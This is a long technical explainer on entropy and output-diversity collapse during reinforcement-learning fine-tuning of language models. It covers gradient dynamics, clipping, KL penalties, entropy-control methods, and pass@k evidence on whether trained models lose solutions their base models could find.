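The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Eight random reference policies gave the same pattern, averaging 99.6% validity and 0.23 nats of entropy at $\beta = 0.02$.

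The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. In a fully valid bigram policy, each second token can follow only one first token, so the policy can cover at most three sequences. But covering three sequences still scores higher on the objective than covering one. If all 27 sequences were equally likely under the reference policy, at $\beta = 0.1$ the filtered model would score 0.89, a policy that splits evenly among 000, 111 and 222 would score 0.78, and one that always produces 000 would score 0.67. The restriction therefore rules out six of the nine valid sequences, and gradient ascent loses two more by stopping at a lower-scoring policy.

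Dymetman removed the restriction, so the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent still collapsed at small $\beta$. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on where training starts as well as on the objective.

In this example, the bigram policy that minimizes *forward* KL from the filtered model keeps more of the valid sequences, but only 39% of the sequences it generates are valid. It is unclear how severe the restriction is for a large network, which can represent far more than a bigram model.

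### How gradient ascent separates equally good answers

Sinha and colleagues claim that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. Their analysis gives each answer $i$ its own logit $z_i$. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the policy's average reward $\bar r$. Differentiating the average reward with respect to a logit shows how gradient ascent with very small steps changes it:

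$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r) - p_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

The factor $p_i$ gives common answers larger updates. If both answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the policy's success rate is $\mu$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (p_i - p_j)(1-\mu)$$

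The more common answer pulls ahead, as Sinha and colleagues say, but their conclusion that the ratio grows exponentially does not hold. Exponential growth would require the right-hand side to stay above some positive value, and it shrinks toward zero as the success rate approaches 1.

Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 50%. Under the equations, the sum of the logits and the difference $e^{-z_j} - e^{-z_i}$ stay constant, so we can calculate the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities at any success rate.

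| Success rate | Ratio of the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 12.8 |
| 99.99% | 38 |

Late in training, each tenfold reduction in errors takes about ten times as long and roughly triples the ratio of the more common correct answer to the less common one. This ratio grows without limit, so in this idealized setting, endless training would collapse the policy onto the more common answer. But the ratio grows only in rough proportion to the square root of training time, and at 99% accuracy the less common answer still makes up 17% of correct responses, down from 40%.

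GRPO speeds up the drift by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. When groups are large, this replaces the factor $1-\mu$ with $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$. At 99% accuracy ($\mu = 0.99$), the factor is about 0.10 instead of 0.01.

Sinha and colleagues add that the result holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains average reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective by replacing each reward with $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. At the target distribution, this quantity is the same for every answer, so all the advantages are zero and the drift stops. When the two answers have equal rewards, the force that restores their ratio is proportional to $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.001$ training may finish long before the penalty has corrected one answer's early lead.

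The drift also depends on the update rule. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes instead of how much the logits change. It removes the factor $p_i$, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = r_i - r_j$$

Under this rule, two equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio, and training from the reference policy leads to the filtered model. After training for time $t$, the policy equals the target distribution for $\beta = 1/t$, even though the objective has no KL penalty. If the rewards differ, the ratio grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues summarize their theorem by stating that the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference. That summary describes this rule better than the one they analyze.

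Neither equation describes a real network exactly, because each parameter change affects many answers at once. Another complication is that a model can reach some answers in several ways. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a policy to move through a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early on but ended up choosing the first almost every time. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimal policy would make all 42 paths equally likely and reach the second endpoint 17% of the time, so the trained policy was again narrower than the optimum.

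### Answers that the samples miss

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small group of responses to each prompt. A valid answer with a 2% probability is absent from $0.98^8$, or 85%, of groups of eight and from 27% of groups of 64.

In the model with separate logits, an unsampled answer's logit does not change, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If the group includes both correct and wrong responses, the logits of the sampled correct answers rise. Each such group that misses a rare valid answer therefore makes it less likely relative to the common ones. The rare answer can recover only when a group includes it, and the prompt may not come up often enough for it to be sampled. Over ten passes with groups of eight, an answer that stays at 2% probability has a 20% chance of never appearing.

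Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the sampled updates average out to the exact gradient, so missing answers add noise instead of a systematic bias. With separate logits and no noise, the answer that is most probable at the start remains so. But when there is noise, the gradient amplifies whichever answer the noise has put ahead, which could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on 2 although 1 was more probable at the start.

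Larger groups reduce this problem but require proportionally more computation. They do not remove the factor $p_i$, which is present even when training uses the exact gradient.

### Why token entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, apply the same kind of analysis to tokens. For text so far $s$, next token $a$, advantage $A$ and learning rate $\eta$, one small gradient step changes the token entropy by approximately

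$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

For the natural gradient, the second argument of the covariance is $A(s,a)$. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%. If only the more probable token leads to a correct answer, the covariance is 0.22 and entropy falls. If only the less probable one does, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises. Entropy falls during most training because a pretrained model's more probable tokens tend to be the better ones.

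Cui and colleagues checked this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the curve of the fall in entropy. The covariance was higher on easier problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness. The derivation assumes separate logits, but *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for shared parameters, in which the effect of each pair of tokens also depends on how similar their gradients are.

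Some loss of entropy is harmless. In the five-answer example, the filtered model has lower entropy than the reference policy (1.05 nats versus 1.57) only because it excludes the wrong answers. A, B and C keep the same proportions relative to one another.

### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy $R$ and average token entropy $H$ fitted the curve

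$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. Using only the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. At zero entropy it gives a maximum accuracy of $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on what training can achieve unless something keeps entropy up.

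The curve fits well, but it doesn't show that improving accuracy requires losing entropy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither caused the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of 0.37 nats. They adjusted the bonus's weight during training. Final entropy was 0.31 nats, about 17 times the 0.018 nats under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was nearly the same, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% under ordinary GRPO.

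High entropy isn't a reliable sign of a better model either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best method in the comparison solved 77.2%, and ranking the methods by score did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy.

### What makes the collapse faster

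Jin and colleagues changed one part of training at a time. In the table, accuracy is the average over 64 samples per problem, and pass@64 is the share of problems that at least one of the 64 samples solved. Both are averages over the five mathematics tests. "Updates" is how many times training adjusted the parameters before drawing new samples.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
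|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| 17,000 problems, 1 update | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 17,000 problems, 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 17,000 problems, 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 616 similar problems, 1 update | 0.024 | 45.1% | 69.6% |
| 616 random problems, 1 update | 0.029 | 41.2% | 71.8% |

After the first update, the remaining samples are *off-policy*, meaning they came from a slightly older version of the model. Going from one update to four raised training reward by about 0.1 but test accuracy by less than one point. More updates reinforce the same samples repeatedly, including whatever those samples missed. Petrenko and colleagues also found that repeated updates reduced entropy faster. In their experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while a method that drew new samples after every update lost considerably less.

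Narrower data also lowered entropy, probably because the model trained on the same problems more often. Choosing similar problems instead of random ones had a less consistent effect, and with 5,031 problems the random set gave the lower entropy.

The sign of the advantage also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, final entropy was 0.015 nats, compared with 0.88 when they used only zero or negative advantages. Most sampled tokens already have high probability, so reinforcing them concentrates the distribution and discouraging them spreads it out. Both restrictions reduced accuracy, to 42.3% and 42.7% respectively. Positive advantages can also raise entropy when the reinforced token is rare.

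### Clipping the updates

PPO and GRPO limit how much one batch of samples can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability when the sample was drawn. The objective for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

Clipping removes the gradient for a token with a positive advantage once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, and for one with a negative advantage once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Both $\varepsilon$ values are usually 0.2. The upper limit never affects a token whose probability is above 83%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. But it slows the growth of rare tokens. At 20% per batch, a token needs 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%.

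DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so the same token needs only 16 batches. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics. Removing the upper limit raised entropy. Removing the lower one reduced it, because the lower limit keeps rare tokens in wrong responses from losing probability too quickly.

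Jin and colleagues compared several settings, mainly with four updates per batch.

| Clipping | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Raising the upper limit increased entropy 30-fold, but pass@64 improved by only 2.5 points and accuracy fell slightly. Two of the tests have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either raises the pass@64 average by 0.7 points.

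Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, one batch can't lower entropy by more than 20% or raise it by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. This protects little over many batches, since ten reductions of 20% leave only 11% of the original entropy. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay within the limits, because it applies only to sampled tokens and a step can overshoot a limit before clipping takes effect.

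Asymmetric clipping addresses the slow growth of rare tokens and the damage from reusing a batch. It does not help with answers that are never sampled, and common answers still receive more updates than rare ones.

Numerical precision can change the effect of clipping. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before computing the ratio. In their DAPO runs, the rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, though it changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. After they removed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in one DAPO setting rose quickly instead of collapsing.

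They attribute the large measured effect to rounding, which they say biases the ratio upward, but this bias alone probably doesn't explain it. For a token with a probability of about 1%, their formula gives an average bias of less than 0.01%, which is tiny compared with a limit of 20%.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two controls that act on the few tokens with the largest covariance. They score each sampled token $i$ by

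$$c_i = \big(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. At the start of training, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. *Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the update. *KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens (0.02% for the larger model) and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the samples. This is different from the usual KL penalty, which covers every token and uses the reference policy.

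The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Upper limit 0.28 | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

After GRPO's entropy leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Clip-Cov matched GRPO's 45.0% accuracy and raised pass@64 from 71.3% to 75.8%. KL-Cov raised pass@64 to 74.4% but lowered accuracy to 43.5%. These results are stronger evidence that the methods improve coverage than that they improve accuracy.

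Clip-Cov may have mostly protected rare tokens from punishment, much like the lower clipping limit, although Cui and colleagues describe its targets as tokens that are both probable and advantageous. A log-probability can't be greater than zero, so it can exceed the batch average by at most the average token entropy, which was 0.37 nats in Jin and colleagues' starting model. With eight responses per prompt, the largest possible advantage in GRPO is about 2.65. A probable token in a correct response can then score at most about 0.98 (0.37 × 2.65), just below the threshold of 1. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong response scores about 4.2 if its advantage is −1. This conclusion assumes that Cui and colleagues' models started with similar entropy.

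Another experiment by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this. They removed the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov does, but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.058 nats, compared with 0.21 for Clip-Cov.

Clip-Cov's stability varies between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a Clip-Cov run on multi-step tasks in which entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 within 400 training steps. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every response fails, the advantages in most groups are all zero, so Clip-Cov has no useful signal to preserve.

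Both methods make token probabilities concentrate more slowly, but neither restores a fixed ratio between two correct answers or creates updates for an answer missing from the samples.

### What a stronger KL penalty does to accuracy

A KL penalty is the most direct remedy for drift among correct answers because it gives training a stopping point. But when Cui and colleagues added one in RLVR, it stabilized entropy and reduced accuracy. They also tried ordinary entropy bonuses with four weights: 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 stabilized entropy but did not outperform the other baselines, and 0.01 made entropy explode.

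The target distribution alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ solves it 99.96% of the time, and even perfect accuracy requires a divergence of only 2.3 nats. A trained network usually changes much more than accuracy requires, including the wording and length of its reasoning. If a 1,000-token response departs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 10 nats, and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ equals the reward for a correct answer. Training may then reduce changes unrelated to correctness at some loss of accuracy.

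This would make the effect depend on response length and on how far the model has to move, so one set of experiments can't establish that KL penalties always reduce accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that the penalty limits learning. Researchers have tried dropping the penalty, ignoring it for some tokens, and periodically replacing the reference policy with a newer one.

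A weaker penalty avoids the accuracy problem but makes mode seeking worse if the network can't represent the target. It also does less to return the policy to the reference proportions.

### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, propose two controls that respond to the current entropy. *REPO* changes each token's advantage to

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(s,a) = A(s,a) - \beta_s\,L(s,a)$$

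Here $L$ is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability at that step, and $\beta_s$ sets the strength of the correction. A positive $\beta_s$ favors rare tokens. In the REPO-D version, $\beta_s$ is proportional to the expected fall in entropy at that step. Petrenko and colleagues show that this is equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it uses less memory because it needs only the probability of the sampled token.

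REPO-R, the tested version, sets the strength to $\zeta|A|$. With $\zeta = 0.05$ and a token whose $L$ is −4, a positive advantage grows by 20% and a negative one shrinks by 20%. After each round of training, the method doubles $\zeta$ if entropy is below its initial value and halves it if above. If $\zeta$ becomes very small, its sign flips, so the method can also push entropy down.

*ADAPO* adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit, which starts at 0.28 and stays between 0.20 and 0.32. The limit rises by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and falls by 5% when entropy is above that value.

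The experiments used 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that use simulated apps. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they modify. With unmodified DAPO, entropy sometimes rose uncontrollably. Across training runs, accuracy was more closely related to the entropy a model kept throughout training than to its final entropy, especially on AppWorld.

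Preserving entropy also helped later training. Petrenko and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one of the two tasks, then on the other. After GRPO, the model learned the second task poorly, but after DAPO and especially REPO, it could still explore. Each curve averages three runs.

The best AppWorld result, however, came from a method with no explicit entropy control. It used fresh samples for every update and the more precise number format, and it completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. This suggests that much of the benefit of entropy control comes from repairing damage caused by reusing samples. Reuse is still attractive because it lets sampling and training run in parallel.

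REPO directly reduces the advantage of common tokens, but only slightly. For a token whose $L$ is −4, REPO's factor is 1.2, while canceling the effect of the token's low probability would take a factor of about 55. Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, is meant to make a correction of that size for whole answers. ADAPO leaves the frequency effect in place and only changes how far a sampled token's probability can rise.

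Both methods also target average token entropy, so they can miss the loss of whole answers. Suppose one token in a response determines which of four equally likely answers is given, and the other 99 tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats each. If the model starts giving only one of the answers, the average returns to its old value once the other tokens rise to 0.064 nats each. The controller would then stop correcting, even though three of the four answers had disappeared.

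## Measuring whether useful diversity has been lost

Average token entropy can stay the same even when a model stops giving three of the four answers it used to give, so a test for lost diversity has to be based on the responses themselves. It also has to fit the user's reason for wanting variety, which may be to get different plots for a novel or just to find one program that passes its tests.

### What each measure misses

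| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | Whether the alternatives are errors, rewordings or different answers |
| Distinct wordings | Variety in words and phrases | Whether the meaning differs |
| Groups of meaning | Variety in content | Whether the content is correct |
| Distinct correct solutions | Variety among valid answers | Valid answers that the samples missed |
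| Pass@k | Whether any of $k$ attempts succeeds | How many different solutions the model has |

Researchers usually measure diversity in wording by counting distinct *n-grams* (runs of a few consecutive words) and correcting for length. To measure diversity in meaning, they average the distances between the responses' embeddings or use a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

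Token entropy mostly tracks variety in wording. Jin and colleagues trained their mathematics model with four different weights on the entropy bonus, one of them negative. Entropy's correlation with n-gram diversity during training averaged 0.87. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.80 on a programming benchmark, 0.67 on instruction following, and between −0.29 and 0.12 on five mathematics tests.

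Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. On story writing, diversity of wording (the n-gram score) rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the fully trained reasoning model, while diversity of meaning (embedding diversity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

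### Pass@k and a worked example

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark score averages this over problems. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, and a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@9 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
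| Base model | 10% | 57% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as good on the first attempt, and the base model overtakes it at nine attempts.

Pass@k depends only on the model's success rate on each problem. A model that produces a single correct solution with probability 10% gets the same score as a model that produces twenty different correct solutions with probability 0.5% each. A decline in pass@k therefore shows that the model has become less likely to solve some problems, but a stable pass@k doesn't show that it still produces as many different solutions.

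Estimating the score also takes some care. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, uses the standard unbiased formula. With $c$ correct responses among $n$ samples, the estimate for one problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two correct responses out of 128 give a pass@64 of 75%. Putting the observed success rate, 2/128, into the first formula gives 64%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@64 on average.

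### Diversity after supervised and preference training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first on example summaries (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT) and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model scored much lower than the SFT model on n-gram and embedding diversity, but the NLI measure showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries.

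The same measures showed no clear loss on instruction following. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

They also tried a stronger KL penalty, expecting it to restore some diversity, but both quality and diversity fell. The target distribution is unlikely to explain this, because it approaches the more diverse SFT model as $\beta$ grows. Training probably did not reach the target.

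This study started its comparison after SFT, so it couldn't show how much SFT itself had reduced diversity. A later conference paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated the stages and found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level and response-level diversity differently. Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using three lines of Olmo 3 models that share a base model. The Think models reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

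| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, and RL had opposite effects on the two. Each stage's effect on diversity therefore depends on the model that the earlier stages produced.

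The RL-Zero figure is less reassuring than it looks, because training that barely changed the models' accuracy may also have had little effect on their diversity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models were 50–61% accurate, close to the base model's 56%, while the final Think model reached 93%.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the embedding measurement using only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable formats, and 57–64% remained on mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, 38% remained on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval.

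The low programming figures are partly due to the measure used. In a comparison of program structure, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs were fairly similar to one another, with an average distance of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but their programs came from a different benchmark, MBPP, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

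### When base models overtake trained ones

For RLVR, the debate has centered on pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of them. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of them trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher at $k=128$. The pattern was the same for programming and visual reasoning.

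Lucky guesses could inflate a result like this. AIME, a competition used in these tests, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would give a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems the model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had an accuracy above zero but below 5% on 25 problems, and for 24 of them at least one response had correct reasoning. Passing a program's unit tests by luck is nearly impossible, so guessing doesn't explain the programming results.

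Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities bound those of the trained model. A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) is consistent with RLVR mostly making existing solutions more likely. The experiment used 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But the base model solved them on 23.5% of attempts, so they were never near the limit of its ability.

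The word "bound" also needs care, because a language model gives every text some probability. Every correct solution is therefore already possible under the base model, even one that would take $10^{30}$ samples to find. Raising the probability of such a solution to 10% would, in practice, be a new ability. Pass@k can only show which solutions can be found within the number of samples drawn.

### Where the question stands now

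Yang tested whether the published crossings were statistically supported. Scores at neighboring values of $k$ come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires evidence that the trained model is ahead at one value of $k$ and behind at a larger one. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after a correction for multiple tests. The evidence for crossings was therefore weak, though the curves may still cross.

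The limit on response length mattered a great deal, because base models tend to write longer responses than trained ones and a response cut off by the limit counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
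| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Yes, but the evidence is weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, with statistical support |

With the longest limit, on a separate set of 1,060 competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss by 128 samples.

The losses came from a few problems. Yang describes two AIME problems that a base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models, training improved results on most hard problems, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even giving it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually didn't help. A few such problems are enough to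 reverse the ranking of the base and trained models at large $k$, because a drop in the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.01% lowers pass@256 from 92% to 2.5%.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest overtraining as an explanation for these losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight responses per problem. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, the model solved 64% of training problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16% at the start.

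The argument uses the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate $p$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $p=1/8$ and $k=256$, this is about $4\times10^{-13}$, so raising the success rate has almost no effect on pass@256. The updates can still concentrate the policy, including on other problems where rare solutions matter. However, one success in eight samples can be luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% occasionally produces one, and its pass@256 is only 23%.

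Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no correct response in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. All the sampled responses to these problems are wrong, so each update can only lower the probability of wrong responses. This result is compatible with the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that standard RLVR gets no learning signal from problems without a correct sample. GRPO learns nothing when every response in a group fails, but an algorithm that gives each wrong response a negative reward still learns.

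Even under standard training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance contributes to both counts. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem could appear to become solvable or unsolvable without any change in the model.

Other experiments found gains at large $k$ with different starting points and amounts of training:

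- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K through 13 checkpoints. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a trillion-parameter model trained by RL without SFT. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, SFT produced a large gain in pass@32 and RL then slightly reduced it.
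- According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, found lasting gains on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and plateaus on others.

The ProRL model is also one of the two small models that fell behind their base model in Yang's test on competition problems. A model can gain coverage on one kind of task and lose it on another, so a single average doesn't show what training did. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting, along with the final score, how many problems the base model solved that the trained model no longer solves.

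The early results therefore describe particular models and training recipes, not a limit on what RL-trained models can do. Later recipes produced models that outperformed the base model at the same number of samples. The losses are still real in some settings. In Yang's training runs, four GRPO models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at about 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096.

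An SFT model in the same experiment solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples. SFT was also the stage at which the Olmo 3 Think models lost the most diversity in meaning. The same training stage can help a model solve more problems while making its answers less varied.

### Which uncertainty disappeared

A fall in entropy can come from fewer errors, fewer rewordings or fewer solutions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, published in November 2026, separates these with an exact identity. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_+$ be the chance of a correct response. Sequence entropy is then

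$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y \mid R=1) + (1-p_+)\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. The other two measure variety among correct responses and variety among wrong ones. If every correct answer also has valid reasoning, the variety among correct responses splits further into variety in solution strategy and variety in wording within each strategy.

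Suppose a model is right half the time. Its correct responses are spread evenly over four strategies with ten wordings each, and its wrong ones over 1,000 equally likely errors. The sequence entropy is 5.99 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the response is correct, 1.84 from variation among correct responses, and 3.45 from variation among wrong ones. Training could change this entropy in several ways.

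| After training | Entropy (nats) | Strategies left |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, four strategies, ten wordings each | 3.69 | 4 |
| No errors, one strategy, ten wordings | 2.30 | 1 |
| No errors, four strategies, one wording each | 1.39 | 4 |

The last model has the lowest entropy but has lost nothing that most users would want. The second model has more entropy but only one way to solve the problem.

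The paper tests this on real models by training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six training methods. A language model grouped the correct solutions by strategy, and its groupings were checked against human labels. *Retention* is the effective number of strategies after training as a share of the effective number before. The table gives the results for the smaller model, in percent. Average accuracy is the mean over five mathematics tests, and pass@64 is for MATH500.

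| Method | Average accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Pass@64 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1 | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
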